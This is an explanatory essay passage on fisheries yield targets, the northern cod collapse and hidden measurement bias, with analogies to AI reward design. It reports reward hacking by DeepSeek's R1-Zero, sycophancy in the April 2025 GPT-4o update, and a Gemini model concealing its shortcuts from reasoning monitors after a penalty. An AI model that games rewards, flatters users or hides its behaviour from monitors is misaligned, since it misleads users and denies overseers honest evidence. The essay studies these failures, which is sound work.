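They consider Larkin's epitaph premature, and think the distortions of the 1970s probably influenced it. They propose treating MSY as a ceiling and keeping important stocks near 60% of their unfished size. This would answer much of Larkin's worry about recruitment and some of his complaint about costs. They concede that no fishery can take the sum of all the single-species maxima, and their proposal doesn't address the question of shares.

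It is harder to say whether Schaefer's curve is sound ecology. Longhurst objects that the bare logistic curve resembles nothing in nature. He describes a study that looked for one of its components, slower growth of individual fish in denser populations. The study found a statistically significant effect in nine of 16 populations and no relationship in three. That is decent support for the general idea, but not for a peak at exactly half the unfished stock. Even a perfect curve would not answer Royce's objection, because it would show managers where the maximum is without giving them a reason to want it.

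### Why the number survived

The British fisheries scientist John Gulland reportedly joked that biologists had shown MSY did not exist, that economists had shown it would be misleading if it did, and that it was the key to modern fisheries management. Environment Hawaii's *Challenging the Dogma of MSY* (2012) repeats the joke.

Simplicity helped maximum sustainable yield (MSY) become the goal in law. A minister can easily understand "the most we can take every year", and a 1988 review that Finley cites found that managers had no practical alternative for predicting the effects of a given catch. MSY also looks objective because it comes from a model and is measured in tonnes. An official can defend it without having to justify favouring trawler owners over anglers, although the choice of what to maximise contains such preferences.

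Above all, MSY was useful because people who wanted different things could sign the same text. A country with a distant-water fleet could read it as permission to fish up to the maximum yield, and a coastal state could read it as a limit on foreign catches. Both could call it conservation, and Chapman later remarked that opposing conservation was like opposing motherhood. Once MSY was in treaties, scientists had to estimate it, and their estimates made it look more scientific. Hey (2012) argues in *The persistence of a concept* that the result was bad for fish, because MSY kept attention on catches and open access when governments should have been controlling fishing effort.

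### Optimum yield

In the 1970s, critics proposed replacing "maximum" with "optimum", meaning the yield best for society after counting profit, recreation, jobs and the rest of the ecosystem. The American Fisheries Society endorsed the change in 1975. Roedel, who edited the papers of a symposium on it, admitted in his preface that its supporters had "pretty much failed to define what they meant by optimum". A US Senate committee had just defined it as the largest net economic return the stock could support, which is close to maximum economic yield. Anglers used the word for other benefits, such as the chance of catching a big fish on a quiet lake.

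Nielsen's example is Murray Reservoir in San Diego. After 1950 the city filled it with nutrient-poor water from the Colorado River, and the fishing declined. Fertiliser would have produced more fish but spoiled the drinking water. From 1959 managers instead stocked rainbow trout for the cooler half of the year, and more than 50,000 anglers a year caught over 90% of the trout. This was probably a good decision, but managers could not have derived it from a yield curve. Someone had to judge that clean water and a day out mattered more than the natural production of fish.

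Optimum yield is in effect a weighted sum of benefits, and the law lists the benefits without giving their weights. For the imaginary stock, a council could defend 600 kt by pointing to profit, or 450 kt by pointing to the extra work for boats and crews. The 1976 act allowed such factors to "modify" MSY, so a council could set the yield above MSY until Congress changed the word to "reduce" in 1996. Nielsen saw the definition's openness as a strength because it made managers consult people besides biologists. It also made failure hard to detect, since almost any catch is optimal under some set of weights.

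### Rewards that are easy to score

AI developers are also tempted to choose a reward because a computer can calculate it and nobody will argue about the result. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1-Zero and the later model R1, describes such a choice. The developers rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and for following a required format. The model had to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a set form so that a program could check it. For coding problems, a compiler ran the model's program against prepared tests.

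The developers chose the simple reward only partly for convenience. They had considered using a second neural network to judge the answers, but rejected it because the model might learn to exploit the judge and because retraining the judge would take more computing. With the simple reward, R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition for American high school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, neither of which affected the reward. R1-Zero also later exploited loopholes on the Reward Hacking Benchmark, so a reward that a program can check is not necessarily hard to cheat.

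During training, R1's developers added a reward for the share of words in the right language, and used trained models to judge answers to general questions that have no answer key. The language reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but they kept it because people prefer text they can read. They added it to the accuracy reward, giving each a weight of one.

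## When fishing distorts the measurement: the northern cod collapse

A fixed fishing rate protects a stock only if the estimate of the stock falls when the stock does. Northern cod, the stock off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, is the best-known case where the estimate didn't. From 1977 Canada aimed for a low fishing mortality, and for about a decade its assessments suggested it was close to the target, but the real rate was at least double. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery. Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich, in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* (1997), estimated that the spawning stock had fallen nearly a hundredfold.

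### A low target and a high estimate

Boats began fishing northern cod in about 1481. *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990), a panel's review of the science for Canada's fisheries minister, gives the average catch in the century before 1950 as about 250,000 tonnes a year, with no obvious sign that the stock was shrinking. Foreign trawlers then pushed the catch to about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, and by 1978 it had dropped to 140,000. In 1977 Canada declared a 200-mile fishing zone, which gave it control of most of the fishery.

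The target it chose was more cautious than aiming for the largest catch. As fishing mortality increases, the weight of fish caught per young recruit rises steeply and then levels off. Fmax is the mortality rate at which this yield peaks. The target, F0.1, is the lower rate at which yield rises only a tenth as steeply as it did at the start. For northern cod F0.1 was 0.20, which removes about 18% of the fishable stock each year. Until 1983 managers aimed lower still, at 0.16, so that the stock could rebuild.

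The quota was the target rate multiplied by an estimate of the stock, so any overestimate raised the real fishing rate in about the same proportion. Baird, Bishop and Murphy describe in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* (1991) how the government's assessment scientists, including themselves, got the estimate wrong.

From 1978 on, the scientists assessing the stock had two indices of abundance, the trawlers' catch per unit effort (CPUE) and a research vessel's survey. The survey always implied a smaller stock. The scientists usually settled on a figure about midway between the two, although they had no grounds for any particular weighting. Between 1978 and 1985 the trawlers' catch rates more than tripled. Some of that increase was real, since the stock grew about 2.5-fold between the mid-1970s and 1984, and this made the catch rates harder to distrust.

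The 1987 assessment estimated the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes of cod aged four and over, and fishing mortality at 0.21, almost exactly on target. Three years later, scientists estimated that the same fish had weighed only about 0.9 million tonnes.

### Hyperstability

Catch rates can stay high while a stock shrinks, which fisheries scientists call hyperstability. A simple equation describes it:

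CPUE = qB^β.

Here B is the biomass, q is the catchability (how effectively a unit of fishing effort catches fish), and β sets how closely the catch rate follows the stock. If β = 1, halving the stock halves the catch rate. If β = 0.3, an 80% fall in biomass leaves the catch rate at 0.2^0.3 ≈ 0.62 of its old value. An assessor who assumes that β = 1 will believe that about 62% of the stock remains when only 20% does.

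| Stock remaining | Catch rate, if β = 0.3 | Overestimate, if the assessor assumes β = 1 | Real F, if the target is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | None | 0.20 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 times | 0.32 |
| 20% | 62% | 3.1 times | 0.62 |
| 10% | 50% | 5.0 times | 1.00 |

The error grows as the stock shrinks, so the real fishing rate rises just when it should fall. In the extreme case of β = 0, the estimate never changes, and a fixed-rate policy becomes a fixed catch, which is just as unstable as any other. Intermediate values are dangerous too. Suppose managers of the imaginary stock with a BMSY of 500 kt aim for F = 0.20 using an index that is accurate at 500 kt but has β = 0.3. Once the stock falls below about 327 kt, the quota exceeds the stock's growth and the stock collapses. With an accurate estimate, the same policy has no such threshold.

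Hyperstability arises because a trawler's catch per hour depends on the density of fish where it is fishing, while biomass is density multiplied by the area the fish occupy. If a shrinking stock abandons the edges of its range but the centre stays crowded, skippers fishing there see little change in their catch rates. Northern cod were especially prone to this problem because the offshore trawlers worked mainly in winter, on fish that had gathered to spawn.

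Rose and Kulka, in *Hyperaggregation of Fish and Fisheries* (1999), found a more extreme pattern. As abundance fell fivefold, the remaining cod and the fleet concentrated in the same areas, and catch rates rose. No positive value of β can produce rising catch rates from falling abundance. If density rose on the fishing grounds while only a fifth of the fish remained, most of them must have crowded into less than a fifth of their former area.

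Better boats and gear have a similar effect by raising q. If q doubles while the stock halves, the catch rate doesn't change, even with β = 1. Baird and colleagues attribute part of the tripling in catch rates to a more efficient fleet, which is why the 1990 assessment dropped the figures from 1978 to 1982.

The series also began when the stock was close to its lowest point. In *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada* (2021), Schijns, Froese and colleagues fitted a version of Schaefer's model to catches going back to 1508. They warn that a baseline omitting earlier fishing can lead managers to set quotas too high for a stock to rebuild.

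### The warnings of 1986

Inshore fishers had a different view of the stock. They caught cod near the coast, mainly in summer when the fish came in to feed. Much of their gear, such as cod traps, was fixed in place and couldn't be moved to the densest shoals as a trawler could. Inshore catches had been declining since 1982, and the fishers blamed the offshore trawlers. Government scientists blamed cold water for the poor catches of 1985.

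George Winters, who headed another division in the fisheries department's Newfoundland branch, disputed this in an internal paper in November 1986, which Hutchings and colleagues describe. Winters found that inshore catches tended to be low when the offshore fleet took a larger share of the stock. He concluded that assessors had overestimated the stock since 1977 by relying too heavily on trawler catch rates. He also objected to averaging the two indices. Both might be biased in the same direction, or only one might be biased, and in either case the average is wrong. If a stock is really 100 kt and one index gives 100 kt and the other 200 kt, a manager who uses 150 kt will fish 50% harder than intended.

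Researchers at Memorial University of Newfoundland reached a similar conclusion in a review that an inshore fishers' association paid for. The department dismissed the review as superficial and biased. But the department's own scientific advisory committee, using the same data, had just acknowledged overestimating past stocks. The committee's revised figures implied that fishing mortality had been about double the target. The committee described the uncertainty as not unusual for cod and repeated the June assessment's finding that the stock had grown.

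The autumn 1986 survey then found far more cod than the surveys of 1984 and 1985. Hutchings and colleagues point out that the stock could not have grown so much in one year. But the assessors had noticed that the bottom water in 1984 and 1985 was the coldest since the surveys began, and that some lightly fished flatfish had also been scarce in those years. They suspected that the cold might have kept fish away from the survey and made those two results too low. Baird and colleagues wrote that this made the jump "much easier to rationalize". Later analysis supported the assessors' doubts about the two low years but also showed that the 1986 result was a large overestimate. At the time, that result was reassuring because it brought the survey closer to the trawlers' catch rates.

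Harris wrote that "false data signals" had lulled the scientists. He thought that if they had been less committed to the belief that the F0.1 strategy was working, they might have treated the inshore fishers' growing scepticism as a warning.

### Three years of knowing

By late 1988 the scientists had two more years of data and a more objective method of fitting the model to them. Early in 1989 they calculated that meeting the target would require limiting the catch to 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous quota. The government set the quota at 235,000 tonnes, a catch that the scientists expected would leave the stock about the same size a year later.

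In February 1990 the Harris panel estimated current fishing mortality at 0.45 or higher, a rate that removes over a third of the fishable stock each year. It wanted the rate cut to 0.30 immediately and to 0.20 as soon as feasible. The panel warned that recent catches could not continue without a serious decline in the stock, though it did not think the stock's survival was in immediate danger.

The advisory committee listed three possible quotas for 1991. A quota of 100,000 tonnes would meet the target, 150,000 was a compromise with the existing quota, and 170,000 corresponded to a fishing rate of 0.40. But the committee also advised that there was no need to return to the target that year, so the group of officials and industry representatives that considered the advice left out the lowest option. The minister chose 190,000 tonnes. Bad estimates had hidden the overfishing up to 1988, but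 after that the government knowingly accepted a fishing rate well above its own target.

Officials expected the 1992 moratorium to last two years. According to Hutchings and colleagues, the two-year figure apparently came from a graph in a press release that projected a more than sixfold rise in spawning stock by 1994. The projections required growth of 126 to 200% a year, while published estimates for northern cod ranged from 9 to 19%. Even at 19%, a sixfold increase would take about ten years. The projections also assumed the latest stock estimate had no error, despite what had happened in 1987.

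### Were the catch rates to blame?

Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?*, re-estimated the historical stock from research surveys alone. Trawlers' catch rates had contributed to the overestimates in some years, but he found no evidence that the assumed link between catch rate and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. This fits the events of 1986, when the misleading figure came from the survey, and of 1989, when the government set a high quota despite better estimates. Hyperstability is still a good reason to distrust an assessment based on commercial catch rates, however sophisticated the model, but it doesn't fully explain the collapse.

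Another dispute concerns whether fishing killed the cod at all in the final years. Winters and Brattey (1998), in *Considerations on the Demise or Otherwise of Northern Cod*, compared two histories of the stock. In the official 1991 assessment, abundance was fairly stable from 1985, while in a later reconstruction by Myers and Cadigan, it had fallen by about 75% by 1991. The reconstruction can be right only if the research survey became about three times as likely to catch a given cod between 1987 and 1991, although its crews used the same gear and methods. Myers and Cadigan suggested that the fish had become more concentrated, in which case hyperstability also affected the survey.

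As a check, Winters and Brattey looked at catch rates in the inshore traps. These rose between 1986 and 1991, which matched the official history, so the two rejected the hypothesis that fishing had driven a long, undetected decline. The remaining explanations were a sudden surge in natural mortality in the early 1990s or a change in migration that took cod out of the survey area. Offshore survey counts kept falling steeply after the fishery closed, which is hard to explain by legal fishing.

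Their case has gaps. They acknowledged that there was very little direct evidence of mass deaths, and the trap records covered only part of the coast in the early years. Trap catches also mainly reflect how many young cod are arriving, so they indicate less about the older spawners. The argument concerns the years after 1986, so it does not contradict the finding, which Winters himself had been among the first to report, that fishing mortality before then had been double the target. A natural disaster may explain why the stock collapsed so suddenly, but heavy fishing had already made it smaller than managers intended.

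Hutchings and colleagues also blame the institution. The department published a single consensus estimate, often with little or no indication of its uncertainty, and withheld survey data from its own scientists who did not normally work on the assessments. In 1995 it formally reprimanded a scientist who had told a newspaper that the cause was "simply overfishing", a view he had also supported in peer-reviewed work. Their documents for 1995 are strong evidence of interference, but their evidence for 1986 is weaker, and they concede that the high survey result may have persuaded officials there was nothing to investigate. The consensus rule could have caused much of the damage without anyone giving an improper order, because it removed the disagreement between the indices before the advice reached a minister.

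### Assessment errors in 230 fisheries

Scientists can check a stock assessment against later assessments of the same stock, since the true number of fish is unknown. Edgar, Bates and colleagues did this for 230 stocks, using 986 assessments, in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (2024). In 756 pairs, they compared an older assessment's biomass estimate for its final year with the newest assessment's estimate for that same year. They treated the newest estimate as the better one because it used the longest run of data. To make stocks comparable, they expressed biomass as a share of each stock's historical maximum.

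Older assessments overstated this share for 66% of the stocks and understated it for 33%. The average overestimate was 11.5%, but 8.5% of the older estimates were more than double the later figure.

The errors also varied with the state of the stock. Estimates made with 14 years of hindsight were half the original for collapsed stocks, those below 10% of their historical maximum, and 23% higher than the original for stocks at their maximum. Among overfished stocks, the error was concentrated in the final year of each assessment, which is the year managers act on. A stable stock then appears to grow in that year, which Edgar and colleagues call a phantom recovery. They calculated that, if past bias continues, 24 of the 230 stocks have collapsed, compared with 13 in current assessments. The paper's headline claim of 85% more collapsed stocks comes from this difference.

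Froese and Pauly (2024), in *Taking stock of global fisheries*, welcomed the result as a likely explanation for why standard models fail to produce sound catch limits. But Steven Cadrin, an assessment scientist, called the findings "invalid", partly because the newest assessments may be as wrong as the old ones (Saving Seafood, 2024). Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist at the University of Washington, replied that many managers already look back at past trends to correct for such errors. He thinks the larger problem is that about half of the world's stocks have no assessment.

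Cadrin's objection has some force. Random errors in the newest assessments are unlikely to explain the average overestimate, because they would mostly cancel out over 230 stocks, but a general shift toward more pessimistic models could. The contrast between collapsed and healthy stocks is more vulnerable, because Edgar and colleagues sorted the stocks by their newest assessments. A stock whose newest assessment happens to be too low is more likely to land in the overfished group, and its older assessments will look too high by comparison. The reverse happens to healthy stocks, so noise alone can produce some of the same pattern. Edgar and colleagues also sorted the stocks by their condition five years earlier and found little change. This reduces the worry but may not remove it, since an assessment that is too low in one year is often too low in the years around it.

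Assessments can be biased upward without anyone being dishonest. Suppose that assessments are right on average, with errors that follow a bell curve, and that managers order a second one only when the first is too low. If they then use the second result whatever it is, the average error is about 0.4 times the typical error (the standard deviation). With typical errors of 30%, the advice would be about 12% too high on average. Something similar happened with northern cod in 1987, when the assessors looked for reasons to doubt the two low surveys and accepted the high one.

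### User approval and GPT-4o

AI developers can also test a product with the same kind of measurement they used to shape it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour developers call sycophancy.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, reproduced in the OpenAI forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

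OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations before release were generally positive, and that the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The programmer Willison (2025) thinks the company's biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of the automated evaluations and A/B tests.

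The A/B tests could hardly have caught the problem. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, the tests tracked how long people used the model and how they rated it. If people give a thumbs-up to both good answers and flattering ones, training on ratings will increase both, and a test that counts ratings will record the flattery as an improvement. Northern cod assessors had a similar problem, because a rising catch rate could mean that there were more fish or that trawlers had become better at finding them. The newsletter estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of other signals, but those would not have helped if none of them measured flattery.

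Like the inshore fishers, the expert testers had direct experience of the system and a vague complaint that conflicted with numbers that looked precise. A developer can't cancel every release that feels odd to someone, and Interconnects observes that relying on such judgments feels risky. But the complaint gave OpenAI a reason to look for a measurement that could show whether the testers were right.

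### A penalty that changed the evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to look for reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

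A developer who counted only the shortcuts in the text would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. Part of the drop came from a change in what the model wrote, so the count no longer measured what the model did. Google cited the case to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

This is closer to a skipper discarding fish at sea to stay within a quota than to hyperstability. Harris lists discards and misreported catches among the inaccuracies northern cod assessors had to deal with.

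### What makes a measurement independent

A measurement is independent here if its errors do not change when someone pursues the target harder. The trawlers' catch rates were not independent, because the search for fish changed the relation between catch rate and stock. GPT-4o's user ratings weren't either, since training rewarded whatever users rated highly. A trawl survey on a fixed grid comes much closer to being independent.

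A survey that is independent of the fleet can still be inaccurate. Its results can vary with water temperature, as they did for northern cod, or drift if the fish bunch together. A second measurement is therefore most useful when its errors have different causes from those of the first. If two unbiased indices have the same error variance σ² and their errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + ρ)/2. The second index halves the variance if ρ = 0 and adds nothing if ρ = 1. Averaging also cannot remove a bias that both indices share.

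The difference between two measurements is often more informative than their average. If the trawlers' catch rate rises for years relative to the survey index, the fleet, the fish or the survey has changed, and an assessor should find out how before choosing a midpoint. Harris recommended new indices for northern cod, including an inshore catch rate and acoustic surveys, and rigorous review by scientists outside the department. Edgar and colleagues also recommend surveys in unfished reserves and a separate "red team" of assessors whom managers encourage to explore pessimistic scenarios.

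For an AI system, the closest equivalent is a test that is never used in the reward and that covers harms the reward could encourage. Developers can spoil such a test without training on it. If they produce twenty versions of a model and release the one with the best score, they have selected for whatever raised that score, including any luck or flattery. They would need a second test, not used in the selection, to learn how much of the improvement was real.

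## What a single-species target leaves out

Even a perfect count of one stock leaves out the animals that eat it, the food it eats, the state of the ocean, and the ages and genes of the fish. A single-species target treats all of these as constants, although fishing changes some of them and others change on their own.

### A predator that nobody fishes

Suppose the imaginary stock, with r = 0.4 and K = 1,000 kt, has a predator that eats nothing else and can maintain its numbers only when there are at least 600 kt of prey in the sea. Without fishing, the predators multiply until they have eaten the prey down to 600 kt. At that size the prey grows by 0.4 × 600 × (1 − 0.6) = 96 kt a year, and the predators eat all of that growth.

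Managers now hold the prey at its BMSY of 500 kt. If the predators' death rate is 0.2 a year and their birth rate is proportional to the prey biomass, equalling the death rate at 600 kt, their numbers change by 0.2 × (500/600 − 1), or about −3.3% a year. Although nobody fishes the predators, their numbers halve every 21 years and they eventually die out.

Meanwhile the fishery seems to improve. The prey grows by 100 kt a year. At first the predators eat 80 kt of that and the boats catch 20 kt. Once half the predators are gone, the boats catch 60 kt, and once all of them are gone, the boats catch the full 100 kt. An assessment of the prey alone would show a stock exactly on target and a rising catch.

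If managers want to keep the predators, the fleet has to share the 96 kt with them. A fishing mortality of 0.08 yields 48 kt a year and leaves half the original number of predators. The prey settles at 600 kt at any F below 0.16, because the predators decline just enough to make up for the fishing. Managers therefore can't use a survey of the prey to work out how many predators are left.

In *Maximum sustainable yield and species extinction in ecosystems*, Legović, Klanjšček and Geček (2010) generalize this result. They find that approaching MSY will most likely drive species extinct in any fishery that exploits a level of the food chain on which a higher level feeds, and they conclude that governments should discourage attempts to reach it. A predator with other prey might only decline, so "extinct" is probably too strong for many real cases.

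In *Possible ecosystem impacts of applying MSY policies from single-species assessment*, Walters, Christensen and colleagues (2005) used models fitted to long records from a wide variety of real ecosystems. When they simulated fishing every species at its own MSY rate, the ecosystems generally deteriorated badly and lost top predators. In a partial counterargument, *When does fishing forage species affect their predators?*, Hilborn, Amoroso and colleagues (2017), including Walters, argue that such models tend to exaggerate the harm of fishing small prey species. They point out that these stocks vary greatly even without fishing, and that predators often eat smaller fish than the fleet catches.

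Holding other species constant can also make a single-species yield estimate too high or too low. In the fictional bay that BCcampus' *Tutorial* (2023) models for teaching, this simplification makes the estimated MSY of shrimp about four times too high, because the shrimps' predators compete with the boats. For anchovy, the same simplification gives at most half the yield of the full model.

### Ten plans for a whole food web

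No fleet can take the maximum yield from every species at once, so managers of several species must decide what to maximise instead. Farcas and Rossberg (2016), in *Maximum sustainable yield from interacting fish stocks in an uncertain world*, compared ten types of plan in 37 simulated food webs, each with about 2,000 species, including an average of 22 fish species. One plan imitated EU practice by setting a fixed fishing rate for each species as if the others didn't exist. The other nine used a simplified model of how the species interact, refitted every 50 years.

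| Plan | Catch, as share of the highest possible total | Fish species that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rates, each species treated separately | 51.7% | 62.7% |
| Fixed rates from a multispecies model, best yield for each stock | 56.7% | 68.9% |
| Stock-size targets, best yield for each stock | 73.3% | 77.6% |
| Stock-size targets, largest total catch | 85.0% | 70.4% |
| The same, with a floor at 10% of each stock's unfished size | 85.5% | 91.9% |
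| No fishing | None | 97.1% |

Managing each species separately lost nearly half the possible catch, even though catch was what the plan was meant to maximise. Stock-size targets did better than fixed fishing rates because a small error in the rates could restructure the whole community of species. The multispecies plans in the table also avoided targets far from the current state, where the managers' model was least reliable. Without this precaution, the plan for the largest total catch achieved 57% instead of 85%.

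The simulated managers knew the size of every stock exactly, and their fleets could catch one species without catching another. The model did not track the ages of fish, and recruitment did not vary at random. The ranking of the plans is therefore more informative than the percentages.

When a fleet can't separate species, maximizing its total catch can also eliminate a slower-growing stock. Legović and Geček (2010), in *Impact of maximum sustainable yield on independent populations*, studied stocks that don't interact but share one fishing effort. In the Schaefer model, two such stocks with the same K both survive at the largest total catch if the slower one's r is more than a third of the faster one's. In the earlier example of Larkin's objection, the slower stock's r was a quarter of the faster one's, so the slower stock was lost.

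### The Peruvian anchoveta

The anchoveta, a short-lived anchovy, feeds on plankton in the cold, nutrient-rich water that wells up off Peru. In El Niño years the upwelling nearly stops and warm water covers much of the coast. W. G. Clark reports in *The Lessons of the Peruvian Anchoveta Fishery*, a mid-1970s review for the FAO, that Peru's catch grew from 100,000 tonnes in 1955 to 3.3 million in 1960. Most of the catch became fish meal.

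In 1965 scientists judged that a catch of 8 million tonnes a year was at or near the sustainable limit, and for a few years closed seasons and quotas kept the catch at that level. Later studies raised that estimate to 10 million tonnes, and the government raised the quota in 1968. Recorded catches were around 10 million tonnes a year through 1971, but the actual catch was higher because pumps often pulverised small fish before anyone weighed them.

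Part of the extra yield was anchoveta that cormorants and other seabirds would otherwise have eaten. The MSY estimate of about 10 million tonnes covered what birds and boats took together. The 1965 El Niño killed roughly three-quarters of the birds, and managers gave much of their share to the fleet. Boerema and Gulland (1973), in *Stock Assessment of the Peruvian Anchovy*, put the sustainable catch at 8 to 10 million tonnes, with more available when there are few birds.

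The birds recovered from 6 million to 18 million after the 1957 El Niño, but after 1965 they rose only from 4 million to 6.5 million. W. G. Clark doubted the obvious explanation, competition for food. The main species dives after fish and could have died in the nets, and bird numbers rose in 1973, when anchoveta were scarce but the boats were idle.

Early in 1972 it became clear that hardly any young anchoveta had joined the stock. Pauly and Tsukayama's *On the Seasonal Growth, Monthly Recruitment and Monthly Biomass of Peruvian Anchoveta* gives preliminary estimates that 483 billion recruits joined the northern stock in 1970 and 127 billion in 1971. A severe El Niño then crowded the surviving adults into a narrow strip along the coast, where they were easy to catch. In March, Peru's marine institute advised keeping the fishery closed to protect the spawners. The government let the boats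 fish until June, and they caught about 4.5 million tonnes in the first months of the year. By midyear little of the stock remained.

El Niño alone doesn't explain this, because recruitment failed before it arrived. Troadec, Clark and Gulland (1980) compared three El Niños in *A Review of Some Pelagic Fish Stocks in Other Areas*. The fishery came through the first, in 1965, with no major change, but spawning failed in 1971, before the second, and in 1976, during the third. They suggest that the condition of the stock made a difference. In 1971 there were few spawners and many fish just below breeding age, which may have eaten the eggs and larvae.

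They found no obvious error in the scientific advice, even in hindsight, and thought the size of the fleet mattered more. Quotas had limited the catch but not the number of boats, and by 1971 the industry was using only about half its capacity. It could therefore remove the adults faster than the government could react. W. G. Clark even considered whether the fleet had caught too little in 1971, leaving more adults than the plankton could feed during El Niño.

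Nobody has settled why recruitment failed, though it is easier to assign responsibility for the loss of the adults. El Niño concentrated them and may have killed some, but the government allowed heavy fishing against advice when it already knew that no young fish were coming to replace them.

### Capelin, cod and a changing ocean

The Schaefer curve is based on a constant carrying capacity, which some stocks have never had. Fish scales in sediments off southern California show that sardines were absent about as often as they were present over the last 1,800 years. In simulations that Troadec and colleagues describe, the northern stock of California sardine would have declined at an average fishing mortality (F) of 0.25, well below its natural mortality of 0.4. Fishing can account for the stock's collapse, but natural changes may have contributed.

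Northern cod depend on capelin, a small, fatty fish whose population fell about tenfold off Newfoundland around 1990 and 1991. Cod store energy from capelin in their livers and use it over the winter and for spawning. When capelin are scarce, more cod become too thin to survive. Buren, Koen-Alonso and Stenson (2014), in *The role of harp seals, fisheries and food availability*, found that fishing and capelin explained changes in the cod population much better than seal predation did.

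An assessment that holds natural mortality constant will miss such a change, and it can matter a great deal. Suppose scarce food raises the imaginary stock's natural mortality by 0.2 a year. The growth curve becomes

0.4B(1 − B/1,000) − 0.2B = 0.2B(1 − B/500).

Both r and K have halved, and MSY has fallen from 100 to 25 kt a year. The old FMSY of 0.20 now equals r, so a fleet that keeps fishing at the approved rate will wipe out the stock.

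The fishing target for Atlantic menhaden, an oily fish that striped bass and many other animals eat, accounts for the species' value as prey. In 2020 the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission, through which US east coast states manage the fishery, adopted "ecological reference points". The target is the highest fishing mortality on menhaden that still lets striped bass reach their biomass target when striped bass are also fished at their target rate. The commission used striped bass because they were the predatory fish in its model most sensitive to the menhaden catch.

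By the same reasoning, managers in the two-species example who wanted half the unfished number of predators would set F for the prey at 0.08, well below the single-species value of 0.20. They would still have to decide how many predators they wanted, just as the menhaden target depends on how many striped bass people want. The menhaden target also protects other predators only to the extent that they need no more menhaden than striped bass do.

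Even with a better target, managers can still set a quota that is unlikely to meet it. In 2025 a new assessment lowered the estimate of the menhaden stock, and the commission cut the 2026 quota by 20%. Its scientists had calculated that it would need to cut the quota by more than half to have an even chance of staying within the target.

A model with several species does not necessarily favour the predator. In *A novel model of predator–prey interactions reveals the sensitivity of forage fish*, the best long-run harvest rates were close to those from single-species analysis, and applying the best multispecies policy cost the predator fishery more than 25% of its profits. Adding a species to the model changes the advice only to the extent that the objective gives that species weight.

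### Old fish

Spawning stock biomass counts a tonne of young adults and a tonne of old ones as equal, but the older, larger fish produce more eggs. Barneche, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Fish reproductive-energy output increases disproportionately with female body size*, calculated that one 30 kg cod lays more eggs than 28 cod of 2 kg each, which together weigh 56 kg, so the large fish lay nearly twice as many eggs per tonne.

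Fishing removes most of a stock's older fish, as Larkin complained, so the stock can be at its biomass target and still produce fewer eggs than expected at that biomass.

### Does fishing change the genes?

Fishing may also favour fish that mature early. With natural mortality of 0.2 a year, a cod that delays breeding from age four to age seven has a 55% chance of surviving the wait. Fishing at the target rate of 0.20 lowers that chance to 30%, and fishing at 0.45, the rate the Harris panel estimated for northern cod, lowers it to 14%. If the age of maturity is partly heritable, early breeders will leave more descendants.

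Olsen, Heino and colleagues (2004), in *Maturation trends indicative of rapid evolution preceded the collapse of northern cod*, looked for this effect in survey data. Cod may mature younger because they grow faster when there are fewer of them, so the researchers estimated the chance that a fish of a given age and size would mature. That chance rose for young, small fish during the 1980s, and the trend stopped or reversed after the moratorium. The researchers interpreted the change as a sign of evolution and proposed monitoring it as an early warning.

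In *Genomic stability through time despite decades of exploitation in cod* (2021), Pinsky, Eikeset and colleagues compared the genomes of cod from Newfoundland and Norway before and after decades of heavy fishing. They found no substantial loss of genetic diversity and no sign that strong selection had spread a particular variant. They could not rule out small changes in very many genes.

Both results can be right. If hundreds of genes each have a small effect on maturity, a large change in the fish may be hard to detect at any one of them. But Olsen's method removes only the effects of age and size. Temperature or poor food could also have changed when the cod matured, so evolution in northern cod is plausible but unproven.

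In *Genomic evidence for fisheries-induced evolution in Eastern Baltic cod*, Han, Reusch and colleagues (2025) found genetic changes linked to slower growth in a heavily fished stock. In *Sustaining Fisheries Yields Over Evolutionary Time Scales*, Conover and Munch (2002) repeatedly removed the largest fish from some laboratory populations of Atlantic silversides. These populations gave the highest catch at first, but within four generations they yielded less than randomly harvested populations. A reward for the current catch would have favoured removing the largest fish, even though this was lowering future catches.

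### When a reward omits something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses the same kind of omission in AI. In its model, a person values L attributes of the world, but the reward counts only J < L of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, which the model represents with the constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state of the world and C increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

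If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the objective ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

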